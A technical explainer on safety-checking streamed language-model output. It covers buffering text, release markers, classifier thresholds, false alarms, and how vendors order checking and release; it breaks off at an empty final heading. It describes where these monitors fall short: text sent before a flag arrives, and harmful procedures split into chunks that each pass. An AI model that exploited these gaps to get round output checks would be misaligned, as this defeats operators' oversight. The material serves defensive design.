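# Checking streamed language model output for safety: buffering, scoring and release control

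## Why is it hard to check text that readers see as it is written?

Chatbots usually stream their answers, showing the text while the language model is still writing it. Many operators also run a safety classifier, a program that reads the answer and estimates whether it breaks the service's rules, for instance by giving usable instructions for making a weapon. Streaming makes this check harder because most classifiers work best on a complete answer, and by the time a streamed answer is complete, the reader has seen nearly all of it.

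### How a model writes, and why services stream

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model takes in the user's request and everything it has written so far, computes a probability for every possible next token, and draws one. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, write this as y_t ~ p(· | x, y_<t), meaning that token number t is drawn from a distribution that depends on the request x and all earlier tokens. The text written so far is called the prefix. A checker can't read the finished answer in advance because the model hasn't yet produced anything beyond the prefix.

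Streaming means sending pieces of a model's output to the user as they are generated. OpenAI's API generates the whole output before sending anything, unless the developer turns streaming on. In the sample output in OpenAI's guide, a streamed joke arrives as "Why", "don't", "scientists", "trust", "atoms", each in a separate message.

Developers stream text to shorten the wait before users can start reading. OpenAI's developer guide, *Latency optimization*, ranks streaming as the most effective way to do this, cutting the wait to "a second or less". The total time to complete the request stays the same, as Microsoft's *Performance and latency* notes. How the text is displayed may also matter. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) cites a finding by Jin and Gong that people accept AI answers more readily when the text appears word by word than line by line, though less so when they need to understand the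 content.

Engineers describe the speed of a stream with two numbers, which Gaikwad (2026), in *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving*, defines in a working draft (an expired one, and never a standard). Time to first token runs from the moment the client sends the request to the moment it receives the first token. Time per output token is the average gap after that:

time per output token = (total time − time to first token) ÷ (number of output tokens − 1)

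Fifty milliseconds per token is the same as 20 tokens per second, or roughly 900 English words a minute, several times faster than most people read. Take an answer of 400 tokens, about 300 words, with a first token after half a second. The last token arrives after 0.5 + 399 × 0.05 seconds, a little over 20. With streaming the user waits half a second for something to read. Without it the user waits the full 20, because time to first token and total time are then the same thing. (Operators also quote tokens per second for a whole server, summed over all its users, and that figure does not tell any one reader how fast an answer will come.)

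### Scores, thresholds and errors

A safety classifier typically returns a score. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, gives a number between 0 and 1 for each of a list of categories, such as harassment or self-harm, along with a yes-or-no flag. To act on a score, the operator needs a threshold at or above which the text counts as harmful. The classifier can then err by flagging harmless text (a false positive) or missing harmful text (a false negative). According to OpenAI's documentation, a refusal can trigger a false positive because it may discuss what it declines to provide.

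Lowering the threshold for flagging text catches more harm but raises more false alarms, and no setting suits everyone. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a classifier with a middle verdict, "controversial", which operators can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The report gives results as F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a classifier misses harm or raises false alarms. On ToxicChat, a set of user requests, the largest version scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another set, it did better in strict mode, scoring 91.4 against 76.0 in loose mode. The people who label such test sets differ on what counts as unsafe, and so do the operators who use the classifiers.

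Error rates also vary with the subject. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that one classifier wrongly flagged 1.50% of the questions in a general chemistry test and 26.05% in a harder one.

When most traffic is harmless, even a modest false positive rate can mean that most interruptions hit safe answers. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) presents an open classifier for streamed answers that missed 30.1% of harmful responses and flagged 4.9% of safe ones on the WildGuardTest benchmark. If the same rates held on a service where one answer in a hundred is harmful, then out of 10,000 answers the classifier would catch about 70 of the 100 harmful ones and interrupt about 485 of the 9,900 safe ones. That is roughly seven needless interruptions for each useful one. Real traffic is less adversarial than WildGuardTest, so the true rates would differ, but needless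 interruptions would probably still far outnumber useful ones.

With streaming, the classifier scores the answer many times over, and every scoring is another chance for a false alarm. The streaming false positive rate therefore counts a safe response as an error if the classifier flags it at any point on the way. A threshold for one score is no longer enough; the operator needs a rule for a sequence of them. HaloGuard 2.0 computes p_t, the probability that the response up to token t is unsafe, and stops at the first t where

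p_t ≥ 0.975, or both p_(t−1) ≥ 0.70 and p_t ≥ 0.70.

The higher threshold lets a single token end a very short harmful answer. The lower threshold catches answers that become harmful gradually, and requiring two tokens in a row keeps one moderate spike from cutting off a harmless answer. Lenin and colleagues tuned both thresholds on the same benchmarks on which they report results, which could inflate their scores, but when they tuned on half the data and tested on the other half, average F1 fell only from 83.6 to 83.3. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) let the operator choose k, the number of harmful tokens at which their monitor stops an answer. A smaller k reduces misses but causes more false alarms.

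### One opening, three answers

Suppose a user has lost the key to a padlock and asks how to open it. The answer begins "To open a padlock without its key, you first need". The model may then refuse by continuing "to take it to a locksmith, since I can't explain how to do it yourself". It may continue "to know how the pins hold the cylinder still" and give the kind of overview found in an encyclopaedia. Or it may name two tools and explain, movement by movement, how to use each.

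A service might allow the overview and forbid the instructions, but a classifier can't tell them apart from the first ten words. Stopping the output at that point will also cut off the locksmith's advice and the encyclopaedia entry, while waiting until the classifier is certain may let the instructions begin. Lenin and colleagues make the same argument using an opening about synthesising a compound.

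Even simple filters that search for fixed patterns can misjudge unfinished text. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026), which studies these filters, points out that a match at the end of a prefix is provisional. For example, a rule for the whole word "cat" fires on text that becomes "cats" with one more letter. Text can also look safe at first and turn harmful later. A response can open by declining and then explain "how it is generally done", and it becomes harmful only where the procedure starts, a position known as the onset.

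Researchers disagree about how to classify an ambiguous prefix. Some train classifiers to detect the onset of harm, so a prefix counts as safe until it contains something harmful. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) instead train theirs to forecast how harmful the completed answer will be. For each prefix, four models write four continuations each, a judge scores the 16 completed answers for harm from 0 to 1, and the average score is the training target. If four answers scored 1 and the other twelve scored 0, the target would be 0.25. The opening "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instruction yet, so it could pass an onset detector, but it gets a high forecast if most of its continuations are harmful.

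Forecasting could penalise an answer for words the model has not written and might never write, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. On harmless answers that share vocabulary with dangerous requests, the largest forecasting classifier flagged 4.5%, against 4.6% for a Qwen3Guard model of the same size that detects where harmful text begins. A middle-sized forecasting classifier did worse, flagging 6.0% against 4.9% for its nearest Qwen3Guard counterpart.

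Classifiers trained only on complete responses perform worst on prefixes. Such a classifier treats an unfinished sentence as if it were the whole response, which Li and colleagues call a gap between training and use. Yu and colleagues measured the effect on StreamSafe, their own test set, which includes the model's reasoning as well as its answers. WildGuard, a classifier for complete responses, reached an F1 of 95.4 when it read them whole. When it read the same kind of material sentence by sentence, it flagged 45.15% of the safe responses at some point. The corresponding rate was 5.71% on XSTest, which contains harmless questions that sound dangerous and unsafe ones for comparison, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the text.

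Training on prefixes helps, but a classifier can learn to judge the user's request and ignore the answer. This can work well on data like the set Lenin and colleagues first used, where 97.8% of the harmful responses were harmful from the first token. They tested their first classifier on pairs of answers to the same request, one safe and one unsafe, and it got only 13.9% of the pairs right. It would have flagged a refusal to give padlock instructions as readily as the instructions themselves. They then added more than 100,000 responses written to correct this, half of them harmful, and false positives across their six benchmarks fell by 38%.

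### Wait for the end, or show it now?

An operator can avoid most of these problems by waiting until the answer is complete before checking it. The classifier then has the full context, but the user has to wait 20 seconds, as in the earlier example, or longer, because the check itself takes time. Waiting also wastes computation on answers that the operator could have stopped after a sentence.

Alternatively, the operator can stream text immediately and check it at the same time. The documentation of OpenAI's Guardrails toolkit describes both settings and warns that, with the second, text that violates the rules may briefly appear before a check triggers. The service can then stop the stream and clear the screen, but the user may already have read or copied the text. *PGuard* (2026), which describes another streaming classifier from Alibaba, starts from this problem that a verdict reached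 after generation is too late to prevent exposure. Requesting moderation scores with a streamed answer from OpenAI does not solve it, because the scores arrive only after the full output.

For years the available classifiers forced this choice. Moderation of model output grew out of the moderation of human posts, which are complete when a moderator sees them. Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, sorted user requests and model responses into risk categories and was also designed for finished text. Some tools from that year, made by Protect AI and Guardrails AI, checked unfinished answers by repeatedly running ordinary classifiers on the growing text. Classifiers built for streaming followed in 2025. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers scored each token, though the company kept the weights private. Li and colleagues published their monitor in June, and Qwen3Guard provided an open classifier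 with a streaming version. By the autumn of 2026, papers on such classifiers were appearing every few weeks.

Even with a classifier that can score a prefix, the operator must decide what the user sees during scoring. The compromise is to hold text back briefly and score it while the model keeps writing. OpenAI's latency guide recommends a similar approach for any output that needs processing before display, in which the operator streams the output to their own server, processes it in chunks, and sends each chunk on when it is ready. *ADTGuard* (2026) applies the idea to single tokens, and SentGuard applies it to sentences. In SentGuard, the model writes its first sentence into a buffer, which the user cannot see. The classifier scores that sentence while the model writes the second, and the user receives the first sentence if its score stays below the threshold. The user stays about a sentence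 behind the model. At 50 milliseconds per token, a 20-token sentence takes one second to write, so a classifier that needs less than a second adds no pause after the initial one.

Holding text in a buffer before release makes ambiguity much less of a problem. An opening about a padlock, for example, is harmless in itself, so the service can release it before the rest of the answer is written. If instructions come next, the classifier can check them in the buffer before the user sees them. Buffering works less well when each sentence is harmless enough to pass but the sequence adds up to a harmful procedure. By the time the score crosses the threshold, the user already has the earlier steps.

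## How do generation, scoring and release run as separate processes?

SentGuard scores text while the model is still writing, which is one case of a more general design with three processes. Each process is a program that runs at its own pace, possibly on a separate machine. The generator runs the language model, the scorer runs the classifier, and the releaser sends text to the client (the user's browser or app).

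Fast filters don't need separate processes. The pattern filters in *Withholding the Completing Chunk* run in a single loop, which takes a chunk from the model, checks it together with the text before it, and forwards or withholds it. Checking 16,384 characters in chunks of 64 took 30.2 ms, or about 0.12 ms per chunk, which no reader would notice. Yu and colleagues report that a call to SentGuard takes 36 ms on average, roughly 300 times as long, and in a single loop the model would be idle for that time after every sentence.

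### Three positions in the text

Buffers between a model and its reader are common even where nobody checks the text. *STREAM* (2026) describes a relay that carries tokens from a computing cluster to a user outside the cluster's firewall. If the model gets ahead, the relay stores up to 1,000 tokens and replays them in order when the user's side connects. Such a relay has to track how far the model has written and how far the relay has sent. Checking before release adds a third position between these two, called the release marker. The scorer has scored all text up to this marker and found it acceptable.

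| Process | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | the request, its own earlier tokens, the stop signal | new tokens, the generated position |
| Scorer | the request and the text so far | the release marker, the stop signal |
| Releaser | the marker, the stop signal, cleared text | text to the client, the sent position |

In pseudocode, with `text` standing for everything the model has written so far:

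```
sent = marker = generated = 0
stopped = false

generator:
    until stopped or the answer is complete:
        append the next token to text
        generated = generated + 1

scorer:
    until stopped or the whole answer is cleared:
        wait for a full chunk after marker, or the end of the answer
        end = last position of that chunk
        if score(request, text[1..end]) < threshold: marker = end
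        else: stopped = true

releaser:
    until the whole answer is sent:
        wait until marker > sent, or stopped
        if stopped: discard the unsent text and quit
        limit = marker
        send text[sent+1 .. limit]
        sent = limit
```

The buffer is the part of `text` after `sent`. The service also has to keep the text it has already sent, because the scorer reads the answer from the beginning. At every moment the three positions satisfy

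sent ≤ marker ≤ generated.

The design's invariant, a condition that stays true whatever order the processes run in, is that the released position never passes the scorer's marker and the marker never passes the generated position. The scorer can't clear a token that the model hasn't written, and the releaser never sends beyond the marker. Only one process changes each position, and the positions only increase. A releaser working from an out-of-date marker therefore holds back some cleared tokens until its next pass, but it never sends uncleared ones.

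The line `limit = marker` saves the marker's position before the releaser sends text, because the scorer may advance the marker during the send. If the releaser then set `sent` to the new marker instead of `limit`, it would record skipped text as sent, and that text would be missing from the reader's answer.

A service can also use the marker to catch programming errors. The filter in *Withholding the Completing Chunk* records how much of the answer it has checked. When the answer ends, the filter compares that length with the length of the full text and scans again if another part of the program has added text that bypassed the filter.

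Scorers differ in how much they reread. SentGuard receives the request and the whole prefix at every call. The guard that Lenin and colleagues built reads the policy and the request once, then keeps an internal state that it updates with each new token. It scores one token while the generator produces the next, so the marker can stay one token behind the generator as long as scoring keeps pace. Because the scorer keeps state, each answer depends on one running copy of it. If that copy fails, its replacement needs either the same state or the whole prefix to reread. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* makes the same point about its filters, and adds that the operator must not change the rules partway through an answer.

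*PGuard* goes further by putting the scorer inside the generator. It computes risk scores from the model's internal states, on a side path of the computation that produces each token, and sends them to the application with the tokens. The marker could then advance with the text, or in steps of p tokens if the operator scores only every p-th token to save computation. The application chooses whether to report flagged content, interrupt the model or steer it, so an operator who wants to withhold text still has to build the releaser.

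The processes may also belong to different products. Microsoft's *llm content safety policy* describes a setting for a gateway that companies place in front of their models. The gateway buffers a streamed response in a sliding window and sends the text to a separate safety service. If that service finds a violation, the gateway stops forwarding the response. Neither the model nor the client needs any changes.

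### One answer, step by step

This example uses the version of the earlier padlock answer that turns into instructions. The model writes 80 tokens a second, or one every 12.5 ms. The scorer works on chunks of 10 tokens, and each call takes 36 ms. Chunk 1 is roughly the harmless opening, chunk 2 names two tools, and chunk 3 begins to explain how to move them. Times in the trace are measured from when the model begins its first token and exclude network delay.

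| Time (ms) | Event | Generated | Marker | Sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | Chunk 1 is complete, scoring begins | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 161 | Chunk 1 clears | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 250 | Chunk 2 is complete, scoring begins | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 286 | Chunk 2 clears | 22 | 20 | 20 |
| 375 | Chunk 3 is complete, scoring begins | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| 411 | The scorer flags chunk 3 | 32 | 20 | 20 |

When the flag arrives, the user has received 20 tokens. The service discards about 12 tokens, ten from chunk 3 and two that the model generated while the scorer was processing that chunk. In practice it might discard one or two more, because the stop signal takes time to reach the generator.

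The model never pauses in this trace. Each chunk takes 125 ms to write and 36 ms to score, so the scorer is idle for 89 ms out of every 125. If a single loop did everything, the model would have to wait during each scoring call. Chunk 2 would then clear at 322 ms instead of 286, and the flag on chunk 3 would come at 483 ms instead of 411. The single loop would waste slightly less computation, since it would discard ten tokens instead of twelve.

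The chunk length and call time come from Yu and colleagues, whose test answers averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks. The speed of 80 tokens a second is one of five they tried. They estimated delays by replaying recorded answers with the average call time. On a live service, call times vary, which causes some of the harder cases below.

### When verdicts arrive out of order or disagree

An operator can score several chunks at once by sending them to different copies of the classifier. This suits a scorer like SentGuard, which gets the whole prefix with each call, but not the guard from Lenin and colleagues, which must process token 29 before it can score token 30.

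With parallel calls, verdicts can arrive out of order. Suppose the call for chunk 2 in the trace takes 200 ms and chunk 3 is harmless. The verdict on chunk 3 arrives at 411 ms and the verdict on chunk 2 at 450 ms. The marker stays at token 10 until 450 ms because it may only move over an unbroken run of cleared text. It then jumps to token 30, and the user receives 20 tokens at once.

Video systems face the same problem. *HoloSplat* (2026) describes a server that turns camera footage of a person into a streamed 3D model. Three workers on each graphics processor handle frames in parallel, and a reorder buffer releases the results in the order the cameras captured them. The server allows at most 30 unfinished frames at a time, which limits its memory use. Video is simpler in one respect, because the server encodes each frame independently, while the meaning of a chunk of text depends on what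 came before it.

SentGuard reads chunk 2 when it checks the prefix up to chunk 3, but clearing that prefix at 411 ms is not enough to release both chunks. A classifier may flag a prefix and then clear a longer one, as the earlier "cat" rule does with "cats". If the marker could move past chunk 2 before its verdict arrived, the same answer might pass or fail depending on which call finished first. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* avoids this problem in its filters by treating every decision to block as final. Once a chunk completes a forbidden combination, the filter withholds that chunk and everything after it, even if one more letter would have undone the match. Applying the same rule to parallel calls means waiting for each chunk's verdict before moving the marker past it.

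The scorer can act on a flag before earlier chunks have been scored. If it flags chunk 3 while chunk 2 is still being scored, it can stop the generator at once. Chunk 2 is still in the buffer, and the operator can discard it or send it if it clears.

Many services run more than one classifier, for instance one for dangerous instructions and another for copied song lyrics. Each classifier has its own marker, and the releaser sends text only up to the lowest one. If the first has cleared 30 tokens and the second 20, the client gets 20. Any classifier can stop the stream with a flag, and the slowest limits how fast any text is released. In *PGuard*, a fast classifier scores everything and passes only what it flags to a slower, more careful one. A service that checks before release would then have to wait for the slower classifier only at the flagged passages.

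### Taking back cleared text

A flag may also arrive while the releaser is sending text. This is usually harmless, because the flag concerns text ahead of the marker and the releaser sends only text behind it. It matters when the scorer flags text it had already cleared, for example because chunks 2 and 3 together amount to instructions.

The service can still withhold chunk 2 if the releaser hasn't sent it, without moving the marker backwards. In the pseudocode, the scorer sets `stopped` and the releaser discards whatever remains in the buffer, including cleared chunks. In the trace, however, the releaser sent chunk 2 at 286 ms, 125 ms before the flag at 411 ms.

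Cleared text stays in the buffer longer if the releaser spreads it out to make the display smoother. At one token every 12.5 ms, the releaser would send the ten tokens of chunk 2 between 286 ms and about 399 ms. If a second classifier flagged the answer at 350 ms, the releaser would already have sent six of them, but the service could hold back the other four.

In the pseudocode, the releaser tests `stopped` and then sends, so a flag set between the two steps comes too late to stop that piece of text. If later verdicts can revoke cleared text, the service has to combine the test and the send into one step that the scorer can't interrupt, usually with a lock that only one process can hold at a time. Even then, text has to count as sent once the service hands it to the network, because the service can't recall it after that.

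### Tokens and characters

The generator counts positions in tokens, but the scorer may count them differently. Microsoft's gateway measures its windows in characters, with a default of 10,000. An external classifier may have its own vocabulary and so split the same text into different tokens. The service therefore needs to record the character position where each of the generator's tokens ends.

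Suppose the scorer clears the first 47 characters, and the generator's twelfth token covers characters 45 to 49. If the releaser sends whole tokens, the marker must stop at character 44, the end of the eleventh token. Rounding up would release characters 48 and 49, which the scorer has not checked.

Character counts can differ between programming languages. Python counts many emoji as one character, while JavaScript counts each of them as two, so a scorer and a releaser written in different languages can record different positions for the same text after the first such emoji. Both must also count from the same point, which may be the start of the answer or the start of the request.

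### Azure's published marker

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI models, shows its customers a marker of this kind. By default, the service holds text back until its filters have cleared it. In an optional asynchronous mode, it sends each token immediately and runs the filters in parallel. The stream then includes annotation messages, which contain only verdicts and three numbers.

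According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the fields `start_offset` and `end_offset` mark the stretch of text that a verdict covers. A third field, `check_offset`, gives the amount of text the service has fully moderated, and it never decreases. More exactly, it is an "exclusive lower bound" on the `end_offset` of later annotations, so every later annotation must end beyond it.

The documentation shows parts of two real streams from 2023. In one, a user asks "What is color?" and the answer passes the filters. In the other, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude" and the service stops the answer.

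| Annotation | check_offset | start_offset | end_offset | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color, first shown | 44 | 44 | 198 | safe in four harm categories |
| Color, last | 506 | 44 | 571 | safe in four harm categories |
| Lyrics, first shown | 65 | 65 | 1056 | safe in four harm categories |
| Lyrics, last | 65 | 65 | 1056 | protected material, stream stopped |

The offsets count characters from the beginning of the prompt, so the answer about color doesn't begin at 0. It appears to begin at 44. That is exactly the length of the user's message when written compactly in JSON, the data format that carries the request, and the same calculation gives 65 for the lyrics request. (Microsoft doesn't explain the two values, so this is an inference from the arithmetic.)

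On that reading, the first annotation marks the first 154 characters of the answer as safe, while `check_offset` indicates that the service has not fully moderated any of them. The lyrics stream suggests why, since its harm filters found nothing wrong with characters 65 to 1056 before a separate filter for protected material flagged the same stretch. `check_offset` stayed at 65 throughout, which fits the rule of taking the lowest marker, because under that rule it advances only when all the filters have finished. A developer who treated the first "safe" as permission to display the text would have shown the lyrics.

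The last annotation on the color answer starts at 44, although `check_offset` has reached 506. The definition limits only where later annotations end, so they can still cover text before `check_offset`. The stream also finishes with `check_offset` at 506, while the annotated text runs to 571. A client that displayed only the characters `check_offset` had passed would never display the last 65, unless it also treated a normal end of the stream as clearance.

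In asynchronous mode `check_offset` reports progress and holds nothing back. The order of the positions becomes

check_offset ≤ sent ≤ generated,

with the sent position usually ahead of the marker. According to Microsoft, annotations apply only to tokens that the service has already sent. The client therefore had about 991 characters of the "Hey Jude" answer when the flag arrived. A developer could restore checking before release by receiving the stream on their own server and passing text on only as `check_offset` advances. Their server would then be the releaser, and it would need a rule for the end of the stream.

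### Older ideas behind the design

A service that ends the stream at a flag works like a truncation automaton, a model from runtime enforcement, the study of how to stop programs from breaking rules. The model was one of the field's first. Fred Schneider's original version, the security automaton, is a simple machine that watches a program's actions and halts the program before a forbidden one. Later researchers renamed it the truncation automaton, as *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) recounts. Because it can only halt the program, it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens, as *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) notes. It cannot enforce a rule that the program must eventually do some good thing.

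Jay Ligatti and colleagues extended the model to edit automata, which can also suppress actions and insert them. Riganelli et al. (2017), in *Verifying Policy Enforcers*, describe such a machine by a function

δ: Q × Σ → Q × Σ*

Here Q is the set of the machine's states and Σ the set of possible actions. Given the current state and the program's next action, δ returns a new state and a sequence of actions to carry out, which may be empty. A buffer fits this form well. Let each action be a token a, and let the state h be the tokens that the machine is holding (leaving aside the earlier text that the classifier also reads). Then

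- δ(h, a) = (h followed by a, nothing), while the chunk is incomplete;
- δ(h, a) = (empty, h followed by a), if a completes a chunk and the chunk clears;
- δ(h, a) = (stopped, nothing), if a completes a chunk and the classifier flags it.

In the padlock trace, the first nine tokens produce no output and the tenth produces all ten. The function returns its verdict at the same instant as the tenth token, but the real verdict comes 36 ms later, after the model has written two more tokens. The separate processes and the marker are there to handle this delay.

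The comparison also fails because a statistical classifier can't provide the guarantees that researchers in this field ask of an enforcer. These are soundness, meaning that everything it lets through obeys the rule, and transparency, meaning that it leaves rule-abiding behaviour unchanged. A classifier can guarantee neither because it misses some harmful text and flags some harmless text. The invariant guarantees only that no text goes out without a clear verdict, which may be wrong. *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, which traces its own approach to these automata, does prove that, for fixed patterns, its fast filter withholds the same first chunk as a filter that rescans the whole text each time. The two also agreed in all 101,653 tests of the production rules. Those tests came from the company that makes the filter, and according to the paper, such agreement is no evidence that the rules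 catch harmful text.

A later refinement, *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015), distinguishes actions that a monitor can block or insert from actions that it can only observe. The monitor can block a token while it is in the buffer, but can only observe it once the releaser has sent it. Azure's asynchronous mode sends tokens before any filter has read them, so the service can block only what the model has yet to write.

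The marker resembles a watermark in stream processing, which handles continuous flows of records such as payments or clicks. Records often arrive late or out of order, so a program that totals sales between noon and one o'clock can't determine for certain when it has them all. Systems such as Apache Flink therefore use a watermark, a moving timestamp indicating that no earlier records should still arrive. When the watermark passes one o'clock, the program publishes its total. A program with several inputs uses the lowest of their watermarks, just as a releaser with several classifiers uses the lowest of their markers. Microsoft's definition of `check_offset` is similar to that of a watermark, since it limits which stretches of text later messages can refer to.

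A watermark is often an estimate, though, so late records can arrive after it. The release marker needs no estimate because the generator numbers its tokens consecutively, which lets the scorer identify any missing verdicts. A watermark indicates only that the data are complete, whereas the release marker also requires a classifier to have approved them. If a payment arrives late, the program can publish a corrected total, but a service can't take back text that the user has already read.

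## Do services release text before or after checking it, and what follows a flag?

Operators can hold the whole answer until it passes a check, check each chunk and release it as soon as it passes, or release text immediately and check it afterwards.

### What each policy guarantees

Suppose the padlock answer from the earlier trace (80 tokens a second, 36 ms per check, a flag on the third chunk) would run to 160 tokens if nothing stopped it. An operator who holds back the whole answer checks it once, at the end.

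| | Hold the whole answer | Check each chunk before release | Release before check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest moment the user could see text | 2,036 ms | 161 ms | 13 ms |
| Flag arrives | 2,036 ms | 411 ms | 411 ms |
| Tokens generated by then | 160 | 32 | 32 |
| Tokens the user has by then | 0 | 20 | 32 |

Holding the whole answer guarantees that the user sees none of a flagged answer. But if the classifier misses the harm, the user receives all 160 tokens. To avoid generating text that will be discarded, the operator can score chunks during generation and stop the model at 411 ms, while still sending nothing until the end. This helps only with flagged answers, and safe ones still arrive two seconds late.

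Under the chunk policy, the user receives only text that had passed the check when it was released. This does not guarantee that the answer as a whole will pass, and the user keeps the 20 tokens released before the flag.

A service that releases text before checking it guarantees only that the stream stops after a flag. The amount of text the user has received by then depends on the lag, which is how much text the classifier hasn't yet scored. The lag is 12 tokens in the trace, but with a slow classifier it could be the rest of the answer unless the service sets a limit.

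### What the services offer

Companies that sell or publish these checks offer different pairs of policies and set different defaults. The table below is based on Microsoft's *Content streaming*, AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* and LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails*. AWS is Amazon's cloud business, and Bedrock is its service for running language models. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit for adding checks to a chatbot, and LiteLLM is a gateway that forwards requests to many companies' models.

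| Product | Default | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI | check each chunk before release | release before check |
| Amazon Bedrock | check each chunk before release | release before check |
| NeMo Guardrails | release before check | check each chunk before release |
| OpenAI Guardrails | hold the whole answer | release before check |
| LiteLLM with a Bedrock guardrail | hold the whole answer | release before check |

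In Azure's default mode, text arrives in blocks the size of the buffer instead of word by word. In the asynchronous mode, Microsoft guarantees that a flag will arrive within about 1,000 characters of the text that broke the rules. That limit is fairly loose, since 1,000 characters is about 170 English words, enough for a short recipe or most of the padlock instructions. The "Hey Jude" answer described earlier nearly reached the limit, with 991 characters sent before the stream stopped. Microsoft suggests the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous mode for internal development tools and creative writing assistants.

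Bedrock's two modes work much like Azure's, although AWS gives no figure for how far a flag may lag behind the text. AWS says its default synchronous mode has "better accuracy" because it scans every chunk before the user gets it. The classifier presumably reads the same text in either mode, so synchronous mode improves what reaches the user rather than how well the classifier judges. The mode is a field in each request (`sync` or `async` in AWS's *GuardrailStreamConfiguration*), so one company could check text first in a homework helper for children and release it first in a tool for its own engineers.

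NeMo Guardrails is the only one of the five that releases text before checking it by default. Developers have to turn on streaming for checked output, and each chunk then goes out before its check unless they also set `stream_first` to false. According to NVIDIA, the toolkit collects a chunk of 200 tokens, sends it, checks it, and moves on to the next chunk only if the check passes. The user can therefore see at most one unchecked chunk at a time, or about 150 words, which is close to Azure's limit.

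The same description suggests that `stream_first` saves only the time the check takes, because a chunk has to fill before release under either setting. At 80 tokens a second, a 200-token chunk takes 2.5 seconds to fill, so a developer who wants text to appear sooner would probably gain more from a smaller chunk.

OpenAI's toolkit can either hold output until the checks finish or stream it, with no setting in between. Even in streaming mode, it finishes checking the user's request before any output appears. OpenAI describes the waiting mode as "complete safety", which is too strong because a completed check can still miss harmful content.

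The same classifier can be used with different release policies. By default, Bedrock checks and releases text one or a few chunks at a time. When LiteLLM calls a Bedrock guardrail, it withholds the whole answer until it passes a single scan, then releases it all at once. For interactive chat and coding tools, LiteLLM offers an alternative that streams text without waiting for the scan, which then serves as an audit.

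An operator can also apply its strictest policy to only a few users. When OpenAI suspects that an account is breaking its rules, it may delay the stream while it runs additional checks. If the answer passes, streaming begins, and if it fails, the user receives no tokens. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, similar delays can affect some requests on those two subjects in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI adds that a notice about such a check doesn't by itself mean that it has found a violation. This approach spares most users the long wait, though a biologist with a legitimate question may still face it.

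### Masking personal data

Some checks edit an answer instead of stopping it. Bedrock's filters for sensitive information can replace a name or an email address with a tag such as {NAME} or {EMAIL}, according to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. If the model writes "Contact Anna at anna@example.com", the user would see "Contact {NAME} at {EMAIL}".

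Masking works only if the service still has the text when the filter recognises it. In asynchronous mode, the service has already sent the name and address by then, and AWS warns that Bedrock doesn't support masking in this mode. A developer who switches to it for speed therefore loses masking as well as the check before release.

The streaming guides for Azure, NeMo Guardrails and OpenAI Guardrails don't mention masking in either mode. One sample configuration from NVIDIA includes a check for personal data with `stream_first` set to true. By the time that check finds a phone number, the client already has it, and the toolkit can only end the stream. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide to a separate toolkit for building agents (programs in which a model takes actions as well as writing text), recommends output checks for redacting the final output "before it leaves the system".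 To do this, the operator has to hold the answer until it has been redacted.

### Two designs from 2026

LiteLLM releases text in a burst, so it no longer appears to stream. *Hold-Then-Release Safety-Gated Streaming with Dual-Lane Classification and Abuse-Sample Harvesting* (Assuncao, 2026) describes a design meant to restore that appearance in chat boxes that anyone can use without an account, such as a question box on a company's website. The paper is a defensive publication, which makes an idea public so that nobody else can patent it.

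The model streams its answer into a buffer on the server, in the same small pieces it would normally send to the user. When the answer is complete, two checks run on the full text at the same time. One searches for fixed patterns, and the other is a neural classifier similar to Llama Guard. The system combines their results, using the classifier's confidence, and then blocks the answer, flags it but lets it through, or passes it. Unless the answer is blocked, the server then sends the stored pieces to the user one by one.

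Assuncao claims that a blocked answer leaks no tokens and that a clean one looks the same as ordinary streaming. The first claim holds for any answer the checks block, but it doesn't cover answers they misjudge, and answers that the system flags but lets through reach the user in full. The safety components are also "soft-fail", meaning that the service keeps running if one breaks, so an answer might go out with no verdict.

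The second claim is true only once the replay begins. For the 20-second answer in the first example, the user would see a blank screen for 20 seconds, and if the server then replayed the pieces at their original speed, the last word would arrive after about 40 seconds. A faster replay would shorten the total time but not the blank screen. Replaying the text mostly changes how the answer looks and, depending on the speed, adds either some delay or none.

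The other design combines checks before and after release. *Synchronous and asynchronous content filtering* (Lin, 2026) describes it in a patent that Salesforce applied for in July 2024 and received in February 2026. Each kind of unwanted content has its own detector, which collects as many tokens as it needs. In Lin's example, a profanity detector works on five tokens and a detector for factual errors works on 20.

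A central component records which detectors have read which tokens. The user sees a token once all the synchronous detectors have cleared it. The asynchronous detectors then read the displayed text, and any of them can trigger its removal from the screen. When the answer is complete, the system can run the detectors once more over the whole text and replace it with an edited version. During this check, the user's device may show a progress bar, grey out buttons or disable copy and paste.

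Applying two policies to the same answer is useful. An organisation might decide that users must never see hateful speech, and hold text back until the hate speech detector has checked it, but let profanity appear briefly and remove it afterwards. Disabling copy and paste is less convincing, because it starts after the whole answer has been on the screen and doesn't prevent screenshots or photos.

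Both are designs, and neither the disclosure's abstract nor the patent's claims contain any measurements of delay, missed harm or false alarms. A patent also doesn't show that Salesforce uses the method.

### Ending the answer

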